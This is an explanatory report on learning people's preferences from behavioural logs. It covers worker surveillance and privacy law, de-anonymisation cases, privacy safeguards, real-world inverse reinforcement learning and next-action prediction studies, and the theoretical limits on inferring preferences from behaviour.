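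Much of the dispute concerns third-party trackers, code that reports a visitor's activity to an outside company. One worker's network log from May recorded connections to Fullstory, LinkedIn, Google and several others, according to EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026). In the French complaint, noyb alleges that Fullstory logged cursor activity and keyboard input. DiPLab, a Paris research collective that worked with noyb, found that the resulting file could be turned into a video replay of a work session, according to a Reuters report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Complaints Against Scale AI* (2026). Outlier acknowledges in its *Privacy Policy* that it shares personal information with social media and advertising networks for marketing.

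Scale rejected the allegations the next day as "unfounded and inaccurate". It told Reuters that it discloses its practices and requires consent, and that it uses the tools to verify identities, prevent fraud and pay people correctly. No regulator had found any wrongdoing by early November.

Scale also has a separate screen-recording tool for some projects. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) describes the company's notice about it. The tool takes a screenshot about once a minute and can capture notifications, other tabs and information about third parties. Workers may refuse, but they then lose access to paid sessions on projects that require it. In the notice, Scale cites its "legitimate interests" as the legal ground and explicitly does not rely on consent, which is hard to reconcile with its public reply. It deletes ordinary screenshots after seven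 days unless it selects them for an investigation. That may be long enough to check a timesheet, but researchers learning preferences from the screenshots would want to keep them for years.

### Scripts that replay a visit

In November 2017, Princeton researchers Steven Englehardt, Gunes Acar and Arvind Narayanan published a study of session-replay scripts, including Fullstory's. Website owners install these scripts to see where visitors get stuck. A script sends the visitor's mouse movements, scrolling and typing, along with the contents of the page, to an outside company that can play the visit back like a video. The researchers looked at scripts from seven companies and found at least one of them on 482 of the 50,000 most visited websites.

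The scripts sent text as people typed it, even if they never submitted the form. Masking often failed. For example, the scripts skipped password fields, but some mobile login pages put the password in an ordinary text field, which the scripts recorded. The pharmacy chain Walgreens had masked many parts of its site by hand, but Fullstory still received medical conditions and prescriptions alongside users' names.

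A replay script records each page a visitor sees together with what they do on it, which is the data that inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) needs. Hundreds of sites were already collecting this data for other reasons in the same year that Steinhardt and Evans suggested platforms could store it, and probably few visitors knew.

### Removing names does not make a log anonymous

Removing names before anyone studies the data, as companies usually say they do, can still leave each person's records linked together. In August 2006, AOL's research division put about 20 million search queries from roughly 650,000 users online. It had replaced each username with a number, but it used the same number for all of that person's searches over three months.

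Within days, the New York Times reporters Michael Barbaro and Tom Zeller identified user 4417749 as Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow. They traced her through her searches for landscapers in Lilburn, Georgia, houses sold in a particular subdivision and several people with the surname Arnold. She confirmed that the searches were hers. AOL took the file down, but copies had already spread.

Arnold's log was also easy to misread. It included searches for hand tremors, dry mouth and bipolar disorder, which seem to come from someone who is ill, but she told the reporters that she often looked up medical conditions for her friends.

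Netflix released about 100 million film ratings by 480,000 subscribers for a contest to improve its recommendations. Each rating had a date and a random subscriber number, and the data contained no typed words. In *Robust De-anonymization of Large Sparse Datasets* (2008), Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov worked out how much an outsider would need to know about a subscriber to find that person's record.

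Their algorithm scores every record in the data by how well it matches the few ratings the outsider knows. It weights each film by 1 divided by the logarithm of the number of people who rated it, so agreement on an obscure film counts for more than agreement on a hit. A film with 50 ratings counts about three times as much as one with 100,000. The algorithm then measures the gap between the best and second-best scores, in standard deviations, and reports no match if the gap is small. This guards against false matches when the person is not in the data.

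Narayanan and Shmatikov's method singled out 99% of Netflix records using eight ratings, even if two were completely wrong and the dates were off by up to two weeks. Two ratings with dates accurate to within three days were enough to single out 68%. They also tried the method on a few dozen people who had posted public ratings on the film site IMDb and found two apparent matches, but could not confirm them. Netflix cancelled a planned second contest in 2010 after a lawsuit and questions from the US Federal Trade Commission.

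The attack works because hardly any two people rate the same handful of films at about the same time. An average subscriber in that data had about 210 ratings. VK's log has about 4,080 videos per person, which gives an attacker more to match, but it is harder to attack in other ways because it has no timestamps and an outsider would first have to work out which video is which. A screenshot often identifies the person directly because it shows their name.

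### What European law requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the main European privacy law, covers information about anyone who could be identified by means reasonably likely to be used. Replacing names with numbers therefore does not normally take a log outside the law. However, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in September 2025 that such data may fall outside it for a recipient who has no realistic way of identifying anyone. The law still applies to the platform itself, which can link the numbers back to accounts.

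Anyone who reuses a log needs a legal basis, and the realistic ones for preference learning are consent and legitimate interests. Consent must be free, specific and as easy to withdraw as to give. European regulators doubt that employees can normally give it freely to an employer. A company that relies on legitimate interests must show that it needs the data for a lawful aim and that people's rights do not outweigh that aim. The European Data Protection Board, made up of the national regulators, accepted in December 2024 that this basis can support AI training in some cases. Under the ePrivacy Directive, a website that uses trackers also needs consent to read information from a visitor's device, unless the service the visitor asked for strictly requires it.

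*Purpose limitation* means that a company may not collect data for one purpose and then use it for an incompatible one. Kleanthi Sardeli, a lawyer at noyb, argued in Paul and Sterling's report that colleagues at Meta had written their chats for work and that feeding them to an AI model was incompatible with that purpose. Meta told the Irish regulator that European employees' data was not part of the tool's "primary purpose". Whether the capture was merely incidental could affect the outcome. The regulator had not opened a formal investigation by 1 June, according to The Next Web's *Meta’s employee mouse-click tracking tool is collecting EU data* (2026). A platform that kept logs to run its feed and later used them to infer people's values would face the same objection. However, the GDPR treats scientific research as compatible with the original purpose if suitable safeguards are in place.

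*Data minimisation* limits a company to the data it needs. In a 2024 case that the campaigner Max Schrems brought against Meta, the Court of Justice ruled that a platform may not use everything it holds on a person for targeted advertising without limits on time or type of data. The principle is hard to reconcile with IRL, which was appealing partly because almost any record might help. An analyst cannot easily predict which part of the screen will explain a choice.

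The strictest rules concern sensitive data, such as information about health, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation. The GDPR forbids its use unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. In 2023 the Court held that if a company collects data as a block and cannot separate out the sensitive items, the ban applies to the whole block even if it contains only one such item. A year of screenshots almost certainly contains at least one sensitive item, and it may not be about the person who agreed to the recording. Mina can give explicit consent only for her own health details, not for her sister's.

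People also have a right to see their data and, in many cases, to have it deleted. Meta told staff that it had "dissociated" the MCI recordings from their identities, a step meant to protect them, and so could not look up or delete any individual's data.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed loosening some of these rules in its Digital Omnibus package. The package would confirm legitimate interests as a possible basis for developing AI and allow some leftover sensitive data in training sets. A proposal has no legal force until the European Parliament and the member states adopt it, and noyb filed its October 2026 complaints under the GDPR. Wolters Kluwer's *Everywhere at Once* questions whether the GDPR, which grew out of consumer protection, was likely to protect workers well.

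The Digital Services Act gives outside researchers access to data from platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers apply to a national regulator, which checks that they belong to a research organisation, are independent of commercial interests and can keep the data secure. Detailed rules that took effect in October 2025 give examples of data researchers may request, including histories of what individual users saw and how they engaged with it. These histories are close to the logs that preference learning needs.

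To get data under the DSA, researchers have to study systemic risks in the EU, such as harm to elections, minors or mental well-being. A study of whether a feed's ranking makes people miserable could qualify, but a project to train an assistant on people's preferences probably could not. The DSA also doesn't require platforms to start saving screens, and the GDPR still applies to whatever data the researchers receive.

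### Safeguards and what they cost

Asking for consent before recording is the most direct safeguard, but people who agree may differ from those who refuse. Suppose 10% of a platform's users opt in, and 60% of them like recipes, compared with 30% of everyone else. An estimate based on the volunteers would be 60%, while the true figure for all users is 33%. Recruiting more volunteers of the same kind would not correct this error. Adjusting for age or country would correct it only as far as those characteristics account for the difference between the two groups.

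A pause button like Meta's makes this worse. People will pause recording when they deal with doctors, banks or family quarrels, so the log will lack many of the decisions that matter most to them.

*Masking* means blanking out text, faces or form fields before storage. The Walgreens case suggests that blanking everything except what someone has approved is safer than listing what to hide. On a public feed, this may lose little useful data, since a platform can store which posts it showed and leave out private messages. Deletion is harder to handle because when someone deletes a post, the platform should presumably remove its stored copy, which leaves a gap in the rebuilt screen of everyone who saw it.

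*Storage on the user's device* keeps the recordings away from the company. Microsoft did this with Recall, a Windows feature that regularly saves screenshots so that people can search what they have seen. Soon after Microsoft announced it in May 2024, security researchers found that test versions kept text extracted from the screenshots in an unencrypted database, which malicious software could read. Microsoft postponed the feature, encrypted the data and made Recall opt-in before releasing it in 2025. Mina's sister gains little from local storage, because her messages are still saved in an archive she never agreed to.

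*Federated learning* trains a shared model on phones' logs without collecting them. A server sends the current model to many phones, each phone updates the model using its own log, and only the updates go back to be averaged. The updates can still leak information. In 2019 Ligeng Zhu, Zhijian Liu and Song Han reconstructed images and text from the model updates computed on them. Developers can add encryption that reveals only the sum of many phones' updates. Phones usually take part only while charging and on Wi-Fi, so people whose phones rarely meet both conditions are under-represented.

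For preference learning, the greater drawback is that analysts who receive only averaged updates cannot look at the raw sessions. Many errors in IRL come from the behavioural model, and people often find them by looking at the data. If Mina clicked post A 40 times because post B was at the bottom edge of her screen, an analyst watching the sessions might notice. Without the sessions, the analyst would have to suspect the problem in advance and write a test for it.

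*Differential privacy* limits how much a published result can depend on any one person. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ only in one person's data. A procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for every set of possible results S,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S)

With ε = 1, for instance, including Mina's data can make any result at most about 2.7 times as likely. The standard way to protect a count is to add random noise proportional to the most one person could change the count, divided by ε.

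Suppose a million users each choose between posts A and B 100 times, as Mina did. One person can change the total number of clicks on A by at most 100, so with ε = 1 the noise has a standard deviation of about 141 clicks, which is negligible in a total of 100 million choices. If the platform gives Mina's own count the same protection, the noise is just as large, but her count can only lie between 0 and 100, so the noise hides her 73 clicks on A.

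Differential privacy therefore works well for learning what people in general prefer, but badly for sending a company one user's reward function. A platform could learn a general model under differential privacy and then let Mina's phone privately adapt it to her. This is probably the best available combination, although researchers could not check what the phone had inferred.

In 2020 Facebook gave academics figures on how many people had viewed and clicked about 38 million web links. It used differential privacy, which adds random noise to figures to protect individuals. In 2021 Fabio Giglietto, a researcher at the University of Urbino, noticed that the figures did not match another Facebook report, and the company admitted that it had left out about half of its US users. The noise had not caused the error, but outsiders without the raw records could find it only by comparing sets of published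 totals.

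## Studies that infer preferences or predict actions from real logs

The clearest success of IRL on logged behaviour comes from driving. Google Maps can record the routes people take when they navigate with it. In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes and colleagues (2023) used more than 100 million of these trips to learn what drivers care about besides arriving quickly. They described it at the time as the largest published real-world study of IRL.

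### Drivers' routes in Google Maps

Each state in this study is a stretch of road, and each action is a turn onto the next stretch. The worldwide road graph has about 200 million states. The driver receives a negative reward for each stretch until reaching the destination. The researchers knew each road's length, surface, speed limit, type and expected travel time, but not the rewards.

The trips came from two weeks of use in active navigation mode, with identifying details removed. The researchers dropped trips that contained loops, had poor GPS signals or were unusually long. They trained on 110 million trips and tested on 10 million from different dates. An average drive covered 9.7 km and about 100 stretches of road.

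Their starting point was maximum-entropy IRL, a 2008 method that applies the exponential rule of the Boltzmann model to whole routes:

P(route) ∝ exp(total reward of the route)

Suppose three routes lead home, with total rewards of −10, −11 and −12. The model predicts that drivers will take them about 67%, 24% and 9% of the time. Training compares the roads drivers used with the roads the current model predicts. If drivers use unpaved roads less than predicted, training lowers the reward for unpaved roads and repeats the comparison.

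Those percentages are hard to compute because the sum behind them covers every possible route between two points, including routes that circle the same block several times. Considering only the best route takes much less computation, since a standard shortest-path algorithm finds it quickly, but this method handles the noise in real driving poorly. The Bayesian IRL of Ramachandran and Amir is a compromise between these two approaches. It treats the next turn as a partly random choice and values each option by the best route that follows it.

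Barnes and colleagues noticed that the three methods differ only in whether they treat none, one or all of the steps as random. Their own method makes the number of random steps adjustable. It uses the slower random model for the next few steps and the faster shortest-path planner for the rest of the trip. With ten random steps, it gave the most accurate routes and trained 70% faster than the full maximum-entropy method. The researchers suggest that people may plan this way too, weighing nearby alternatives and relying on a rough idea of the rest.

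A prediction counted as correct only if it matched the driver's route exactly. The fastest route matched 38.9% of drives worldwide. Adding hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads raised this to 42.8%, and the IRL model reached 49.6%. About half of all drives still differed from the IRL model's prediction, but often only in part, since the predicted and actual routes shared on average 72% of the road stretches that appeared in either.

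Most of the improvement came from giving every stretch of road its own adjustable number, which is hard to interpret as a preference. In nine test cities, the hand-tuned planner matched 42.7% of drives. IRL matched 45.5% with a simple weighted sum of road features, 46.3% with a small neural network, and 49.3% with the per-road numbers and no neural network. Combining the network with the per-road numbers matched 50.3%.

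The number a model learns for a particular road can reflect something drivers like or dislike about it, such as a frightening junction, or it can correct a mistake in the map. In Nottingham, the map listed a road as private because it had a gate, although the gate was never closed. Drivers used the road anyway, and the model learned a large bonus for it. The bonus improves the directions, but it would be wrong to infer from it that drivers are fond of that road.

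Using the per-road numbers alone predicted the right route more often than using the weighted sum, but gave the routes people took a far lower probability. This would be a problem for Bayesian inference about preferences, which relies on those probabilities, though it hardly matters for an app that recommends one route. Adding the neural network fixed the problem in the nine cities.

The choice of IRL algorithm made less difference. With the most flexible reward function, Bayesian IRL matched 49.9% of drives, maximum-entropy IRL 50.1% and the new method 50.3%.

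### Why routes are an easy case

Driving suits IRL unusually well. The map supplies the transition function, drivers enter their destination, and junctions rarely offer more than a few turns. Trips also last only minutes, so the log contains the whole plan. Mina's feed has none of these advantages. She does not tell it her goal, which she may not know herself.

The study also supports one of the main arguments for learning rewards instead of copying behaviour. Once the model has a cost for each road, a shortest-path search can find a good route to any destination, even one that nobody in the data visited. A system that imitated drivers directly would have to learn what to do at each junction for each possible destination.

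But matching a driver's route exactly doesn't show that the driver was satisfied with it. People miss turns, and they take familiar roads because they don't know about better ones. All the trips also came from people who had navigation switched on, so some drivers were probably just following the app's suggestions. Barnes and colleagues accept that, even after careful data cleaning, the model will learn some rewards that don't reflect what users prefer.

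The preferences are also regional averages. The researchers trained a separate reward function for each part of the world and found that each did worse in other regions, which suggests that drivers' habits or road conditions vary by region. They left personal reward functions to future work.

### YouTube comments and the test for a utility function

Barnes and colleagues assumed that drivers have a reward function and tried to estimate it. In *Rationally Inattentive Inverse Reinforcement Learning Explains YouTube Commenting Behavior*, Hoiles, Krishnamurthy and Pattanayak (2019) first asked whether any such function (they use the economists' term, utility function) could explain the behaviour they saw. Their data covered about 140,000 YouTube videos from 2007 to 2015.

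The decision-maker in their model is a group of roughly 3,500 viewers of similar videos, not an individual. The state is whether a video is popular, meaning it had more than 10,000 views after one day. The action is the group's combined response after two days. There are six possible actions, defined by whether the video has at least 100 comments and whether its likes minus dislikes are clearly negative, close to zero or clearly positive.

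The model allows for *rational inattention*, an idea from the economist Christopher Sims. Finding things out takes effort, so people decide how closely to look and then act on an imperfect impression. The analyst can't see the impression or how much effort attention takes, but economists have worked out two conditions that the data must meet if people are choosing sensibly given that effort.

The first condition is that no other response would have been better on average, given what the group's response reveals about the video. Suppose that 80% of the videos a group comments on heavily are popular, compared with 30% of those it comments on lightly. Suppose also that heavy commenting is worth 1 on a popular video and 0 on an unpopular one, while light commenting is always worth 0.5. Where the group commented heavily, it got 0.8 on average, more than the 0.5 it would have got from commenting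 lightly. The condition holds because heavy commenting would also have been worse where the group commented lightly, averaging 0.3 instead of 0.5.

The second condition compares different kinds of video, such as gaming and news. It requires that the group could not have done better overall by swapping the kind of attention it paid to gaming videos with the kind it paid to news.

The test is fairly easy to pass because the analyst may pick any utilities that make the conditions hold. As the researchers state the test, even a utility function that gives everything the same value would pass, because every comparison would be a tie. Some groups failed, so the actual computation presumably ruled out such a function.

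When Hoiles and colleagues sorted videos into four clusters by title and thumbnail, all four passed the test for rational commenting. When they used YouTube's own 18 categories, 10 passed, and these contained 90% of the videos. The result depended heavily on their assumptions about attention: at most three categories passed when they assumed a specific formula for the cost of attention, and all 18 passed when they set no condition on attention. The categories that failed came very close to passing, which the researchers take as a sign that commenting is approximately rational in every category. It could equally mean that the test doesn't reliably distinguish rational behaviour from other kinds.

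### What the YouTube result shows about wants

Hoiles and colleagues conclude that users prefer to comment on popular videos. This may be true of the groups they analyzed, but it does not follow that the individual users in them have this preference, because a video with more viewers will collect more comments even if nobody cares about popularity.

Their own data suggest that someone watching a popular video is, if anything, less likely to comment on it than someone watching a less popular one. They fitted a curve in which the number of comments is 0.023 times the number of views raised to the power 0.88. On that curve, a video with 1,000 views would get about 10 comments and one with 100,000 views about 580, so the rate falls from about 1.0 comment per 100 views to 0.6.

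The researchers also report that the estimated utilities predicted commenting with 83% accuracy. This figure comes from 18 predictions, one for popular and one for unpopular videos in each of nine categories. Fifteen were right about whether the held-out videos typically drew many comments or few. Simply predicting many comments for popular videos and few for unpopular ones would have been right in 16 cases. Only 5 of the 18 predictions matched the correct one of the six possible responses.

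The study does show that an analyst can test whether a utility function exists instead of assuming it. A failed test would have ruled out a whole family of explanations. The data passed, but many utility functions could still fit them, and the ones recovered here describe the totals a crowd produces.

### Reward functions from visits to a system

A visit to a website is a series of choices by one person, which is closer to what inverse reinforcement learning was designed for. In *Towards Learning Reward Functions from User Interactions*, Li and de Rijke (2017) proposed learning the reward functions of users of search engines and recommender systems. In their example, a child who searches for "panda" will probably click on a picture, while an adult may prefer the Wikipedia article. The usual measures count both clicks as successes, so they don't indicate which result to show each person first.

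Their experiment used logs from an archaeological museum, which recorded visitors' ages. The museum had interactive displays on eight topics, each with three objects. About 4,700 sessions were usable, roughly a quarter of them from children. The researchers described each situation by its topic, the object's place in the order and the time the visitor spent, then applied maximum-entropy IRL to the children's and adults' sessions separately.

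Food had the highest weight in both groups, at 1.36 for adults and 1.50 for children. Architecture had the lowest, at −0.71 and 0.27. Death scored 0.13 for adults and 0.65 for children, which Li and de Rijke attribute to children being more curious about scary things. But the children's weights were higher for nearly every topic, and death ranked almost the same in both groups, sixth of eight for children and seventh for adults. The researchers had no independent evidence of what the visitors enjoyed, so they could not test this or any other explanation of the weights.

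Li, Kiseleva and colleagues (2020), in *Optimizing Interactive Systems via Data-Driven Objectives*, went on to study how a company could use an inferred reward function. Their algorithm estimates what users find rewarding, then changes the system's transition function so that users can reach it more easily. The users adapt, the system collects new logs, and the cycle repeats. On a feed, this would mean inferring what Mina values and then changing what each click leads to.

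They tested the idea on 40 simulated systems, each with 64 states, a quarter of which were worth something to the user. Because the true rewards were known in the simulation, they could measure how much was lost by inferring them. When each action had 8 possible next states, redesigning the system around inferred rewards achieved 92% of the improvement possible with the true rewards. With 32 possible next states, it achieved 35%, and when 60% of the simulated visits also came from users who did the opposite of what served them, it achieved 15%. A feed that can show any of millions of posts next is presumably closer to the harder cases.

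The method assumes that people keep using a system because they get something from it. That is reasonable for many services, but people may also keep scrolling through a feed because they haven't yet found what they came for. Li and colleagues also assume that users all want roughly the same thing, whereas the museum study was designed to show that they don't.

### Reading a sequence of clicks as a ranking

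*IncVNM* (Wei and Liu, 2026) proposes inferring preferences from the order of a person's clicks. It assumes that someone browsing a list of products opens the most appealing one, returns to the list, opens the next most appealing, and continues until nothing else looks interesting. If so, the person finds each product more appealing than the one they click next, and the last one they click more appealing than everything they ignore.

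If Mina sees eight products and opens the third, the first and the sixth, in that order, her clicks give seven comparisons. The third beats the first, the first beats the sixth, and the sixth beats each of the five she didn't open. If the log recorded only which products she opened, researchers could not rank those three against one another.

The method is for products with uncertain results, such as shares or insurance. It learns how much the person values each possible gain or loss, then scores a product by the average value of its possible results. After each list, it changes its estimate only as much as needed to fit the new comparisons. Because it estimates the value of gains and losses rather than of particular products, it also applies to products the person has never seen. This is useful in practice because a share's prospects change from month to month. Ramachandran and Amir made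 a similar argument for learning rewards.

In tests with the shares of 463 large American companies, the eight shares the method ranked highest after 580 rounds were on average within one place of their correct positions. A standard formula that trades off average return against risk was off by about 15 places on average. When the researchers corrupted half of the click sequences with swapped, missing or accidental clicks, their method was still only about two places off.

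The investor, however, was a computer program that the researchers had written to click on shares in order of value. The tests therefore show that the method can recover a ranking from clicks made in order of preference, but not that real users click in that order. People often start at the top of a list whatever it contains. Someone looking for one good answer may also stop once they find it, so that the last click is the best one and Wei and Liu's rule gets the order backwards. The simulation's random errors do not resemble either habit, because each habit would bias the estimate in a consistent direction.

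### Predicting a shopper's next click

Most recent work on detailed logs uses a language model to predict the next action instead of inferring a reward function. The shopping datasets OPeRA and SHOPCART make this possible because they record each page and what the shopper did on it.

Wang and colleagues gave four language models the pages and actions from earlier in a shopping session and asked them to predict the shopper's next action. A prediction counted as correct only if it matched exactly, down to the button clicked or the words typed into the search box. GPT-4.1 did best, predicting 22% of 902 actions correctly, followed by DeepSeek-R1 at about 16%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 11% and Llama 3.3 at 9%. All four models date from early 2025 or before and are well behind current ones, so repeating the test now would probably give higher scores. The test left out scrolling, which made it easier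 in that respect than predicting real shopping.

Wang and colleagues had also collected detailed profiles of the shoppers, including personality tests, shopping habits and in some cases interviews. More surprisingly, leaving the profile out raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 21.5% to 22.1%, a difference of about five actions. Profiles did help the models predict the general type of click that came next, but a detail such as being careful with money apparently did little to show which of the many links on a page a shopper would choose.

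The models also predicted too few sessions ending without a purchase. Shoppers left without buying in 40 of the 902 cases, but GPT-4.1 predicted this 29 times, DeepSeek-R1 five times, and the other two models never. Wang and colleagues suspect that developers have trained these models to complete tasks, which makes them poor at imitating people who give up. This is a serious fault for preference learning, because a model that always predicts a purchase will treat browsing as a step towards buying, when the shopper may only have wanted to look.

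Training on real sessions helps models predict users' actions. On SHOPCART, Lu and colleagues found that the best model without such training predicted 11.9% of actions correctly. Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, improved from 4.3% to 16.7% after training on the logs, and reached 17.3% when each action in the training data came with a written reason, such as wanting something comfortable and therefore looking for high ratings. The reasons helped more with predicting whether a session would end in a purchase, raising the model's score from 27% to 34%.

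Another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, invented those reasons after seeing what each shopper had done. Lu and colleagues state that the reasons are not meant to reproduce anyone's actual thinking. Made-up motives can therefore improve predictions, so an improvement is not evidence that the motives are real.

Later systems replaced this kind of training with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good predictions. Shop-R1 gives larger rewards for the harder parts of an action, such as the exact words of a search, so that a model cannot do well by repeating easy guesses. With an even smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B, it raised exact matches from about 17% under ordinary training to about 28%, though on a different version of the SHOPCART data. Customer-R1 applied a similar approach to OPeRA and trained the model with each shopper's profile. It outperformed both prompting and ordinary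 training on the logs.

These systems train the language model with a reward that is high when its prediction matches the log. That reward does not represent what the shopper values, so training with reinforcement learning does not make this inverse reinforcement learning (IRL).

### LongNAP: what someone will do next on their phone

Shaikh and colleagues used their month of phone recordings from 20 people to build LongNAP, a system that takes a person's last 16 actions, in any app, and predicts the next 8.

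LongNAP first writes a short note about what the person seems to be doing. It uses the note to search its earlier notes and observations of the same person, then writes a revised note and a prediction. During training, a language model scores from 0 to 1 how similar the prediction is to what the person did next, and the system learns to write notes that lead to high scores. The researchers trained a separate copy for each person on the first two weeks of that person's data and tested it on the fourth week.

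LongNAP scored 0.38 on average. The best alternative, Gemini 3.0 Flash with access to the person's past actions, scored 0.27. A score of 0.5 roughly means that the main activity was right but some details or the order were wrong. LongNAP reached 0.5 in 17.1% of its predictions and in 25.9% of its most confident ones. With 20 attempts per prediction, at least one reached 0.5 in 36.3% of cases. LongNAP scored lower, about 0.26, on people it had not trained on, compared with 0.23 for the best alternative.

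Since similar language models scored the predictions in both training and testing, LongNAP might have learned to get high scores without predicting better. To check, two of the researchers compared 300 pairs of predictions themselves, and they preferred LongNAP's predictions in 79% of the comparisons that included them. But a language model also produced the record of what people did by describing their screenshots, so errors in those descriptions affect both training and testing.

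Some people were much easier to predict than others, with average scores ranging from 0.30 to 0.46. One of the two most predictable people used the phone almost entirely to fill in online surveys. They may well have done this for the money, like the person in Steinhardt and Evans's example who does boring work for 99 days. A system that took regular behaviour as a sign of preference would instead infer that they love surveys.

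### Descriptions of habits and motives

LongNAP's notes are a step towards writing down what a person is like. In the researchers' worked example, they include statements that the user puts off writing papers, prefers to use Slack to work with colleagues and likes to share out tasks. These statements are much easier to inspect than a table of reward values, because Mina could read one and say that it was wrong.

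The notes help with prediction. On a sample of five people, the average score fell from 0.38 to 0.30 when the researchers removed the written reasoning, and to 0.32 when they removed the ability to look up old notes. Shaikh and colleagues leave for future work the question of whether the notes are true. Training rewards a note only if it leads to a good prediction. Over time, the notes used for searching turned into strings of keywords, such as "ice cream salted caramel youtube", which are useful for finding old records but contain little information about motives.

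The notes also do not distinguish habits from wishes. Knowing that someone procrastinates is useful for predicting their next hour, but most people would not ask an assistant to help them do it. The researchers have released a demonstration assistant, SleepWalk, that carries out the actions LongNAP predicts, and they warn that such a system could help a procrastinator procrastinate. They suggest asking people about their values and using the answers to steer the system, which would bring back some of the questioning that logs were supposed to replace.

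### What each study could check

The studies differ most in what the researchers had available to compare their results with.

| Study | What the researchers inferred or predicted | What they compared it with |
|---|---|---|
| Barnes and colleagues | Costs of roads, by region | Routes that drivers took on other dates |
| Hoiles and colleagues | Utilities of groups of viewers | Consistency conditions, and responses to held-out videos |
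| Li and de Rijke | Interests of children and adults in a museum | Only their own sense of what was plausible |
| Li and colleagues | Rewards of simulated users | The true rewards, which they had set |
| Wei and Liu | A simulated investor's attitude to gains and losses | The true attitude, which they had set |
| Wang and colleagues | Next action of a shopper | The action in the log |
| Lu and colleagues | Next action and whether the visit ended in a purchase | The action and outcome in the log |
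| Shaikh and colleagues | Next eight actions on a phone | A language model's description of what happened |

Only the two simulation studies compared inferred values with true ones, and in both the researchers had specified the values and the behaviour that expressed them. Studies of real people almost always compared their inferences with later behaviour. This is a demanding test of prediction, but habits, mistakes and the platform's nudges can appear in the later behaviour as well as the earlier.

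Two of the datasets also made it possible to check inferences against what people reported about themselves. Museum visitors could enter their interests before they started, so the researchers could have compared those answers with the weights they inferred. In the prediction test, Wang and colleagues gave the models the explanations that OPeRA's shoppers had typed into the pop-ups as extra input. Those explanations could also be used to test a system that infers why someone clicked.

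## What behaviour can and cannot determine in theory

If a platform's log indefinitely recorded every action a user takes and everything that affects each choice, on screen and off, an analyst could work out the user's policy exactly. The policy is the probability of each action in each state. But inferring what the user wants would also require a behavioural model, which describes how preferences lead to actions, and the log alone could not show whether that model is right.

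### One policy, many reward functions

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell studied a person who always acts optimally. They found that many reward functions make the same behaviour optimal, a problem they called degeneracy. These always include a reward of zero for everything. If nothing matters to a person, all policies are equally good, so a zero reward can explain any log, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out. Ng and Russell used rules of thumb to choose among the reward functions, such as preferring the one that most clearly separates the observed policy from worse ones. That rule excludes the zero reward, but the log contains no evidence that the person's actual preferences separate the policies so clearly.

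Choices reveal more about people's preferences when they sometimes pick the worse option. Mina, choosing between two posts, clicked post A 73 times out of 100, so the Boltzmann model with β = 1 puts the difference in value at about 1.0. If she had always clicked her favourite, the log would show which post she liked better but not by how much. A reward of zero for everything would predict about 50 clicks on each. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch offer a solution to the ambiguity for choices with this kind of randomness, which they call entropy regularisation, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*.

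Even then, several reward functions fit the behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, describe two changes to a reward function that do not alter Boltzmann-rational behaviour. The first, *potential shaping*, moves reward earlier or later. Suppose Mina gives a reward at the next step 0.9 times the weight of one now. Adding 9 for opening a page and subtracting 10 for leaving it at the next step then changes nothing, because 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0. The second redistributes reward among the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the average the same. Both preserve the ranking of all possible policies, so a system could use any of these reward functions and serve her equally well. But this depends on the analyst having the right behavioural model.

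### Separating wants from ways of choosing

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider an analyst who does not know how rational a person is. They divide the person into a reward function and a *planner*, whatever turns the reward function into behaviour, including the person's biases and mistakes. The log records only the behaviour that the two produce together. They also assume that the analyst knows the person's policy and environment completely, so no further observation could help.

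"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" proves that for any policy and any reward function, some planner (a mapping from reward functions to policies) produces that policy from that reward function. The proof is to choose a planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever the person wants. The log alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function.

In the Boltzmann formula, Mina's clicks determine only the product of β and the difference in value, which is about 1.0, not either factor separately. A negative β would mean that she tends to choose the option she values less.

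| Account of Mina | β | Value of A minus value of B | Predicted clicks on A |
|---|---|---|---|
| She prefers A and chooses fairly noisily | 1 | 1.0 | 73% |
| She prefers A by less and chooses more carefully | 2 | 0.5 | 73% |
| She prefers B and tends to choose what she likes less | −1 | −1.0 | 73% |
| She clicks this way whatever she wants | none | any number | 73% |

Another million clicks would make the 73% figure more precise but would not rule out any of the four accounts. If the first account were true, a system that relied on the third would fill her feed with the posts she likes less. Armstrong and Mindermann also apply an earlier theorem about unreliable reward signals. It implies that, whatever a system does, its loss is at least half the worst possible loss under some reward function compatible with the log.

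### Why the simplest explanation does not help

When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann tested this idea by measuring an explanation's complexity as the length of the shortest computer program that produces it (its Kolmogorov complexity).

The reversed account of Mina is almost as simple as the ordinary one. A programmer can turn one into the other by adding two minus signs, one in front of the reward function and one inside the planner, which leaves the behaviour unchanged and barely lengthens the program.

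Some useless accounts are probably simpler than any sensible one. Every account has to contain enough information to reproduce the policy. A program can store the policy and add only that the person wants nothing, or that she always wants to do exactly what she is doing. Either program is barely longer than the policy itself.

A sensible account must also specify which actions were mistakes and how large they were. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of anchoring, in which an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of someone's social security number, affects how much they will pay for something. A full account would have to explain why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine, but reproducing the behaviour doesn't require identifying mistakes or explaining them.

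Given a reasonable programming language, the minus-sign argument proves that simplicity cannot distinguish a preference from its opposite. The proof does not rely on the claim that sensible accounts are more complex, which is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support the conjecture with evidence that people disagree about what is rational.

The same framework covers attempts to change what people do. Armstrong and Mindermann mention advertising systems that manipulate people into buying a product and then conclude that the buyers really like it. The log contains the same purchase whether the advert gave the buyer a new desire or made the buyer act against an old one, so an analyst could conclude either.

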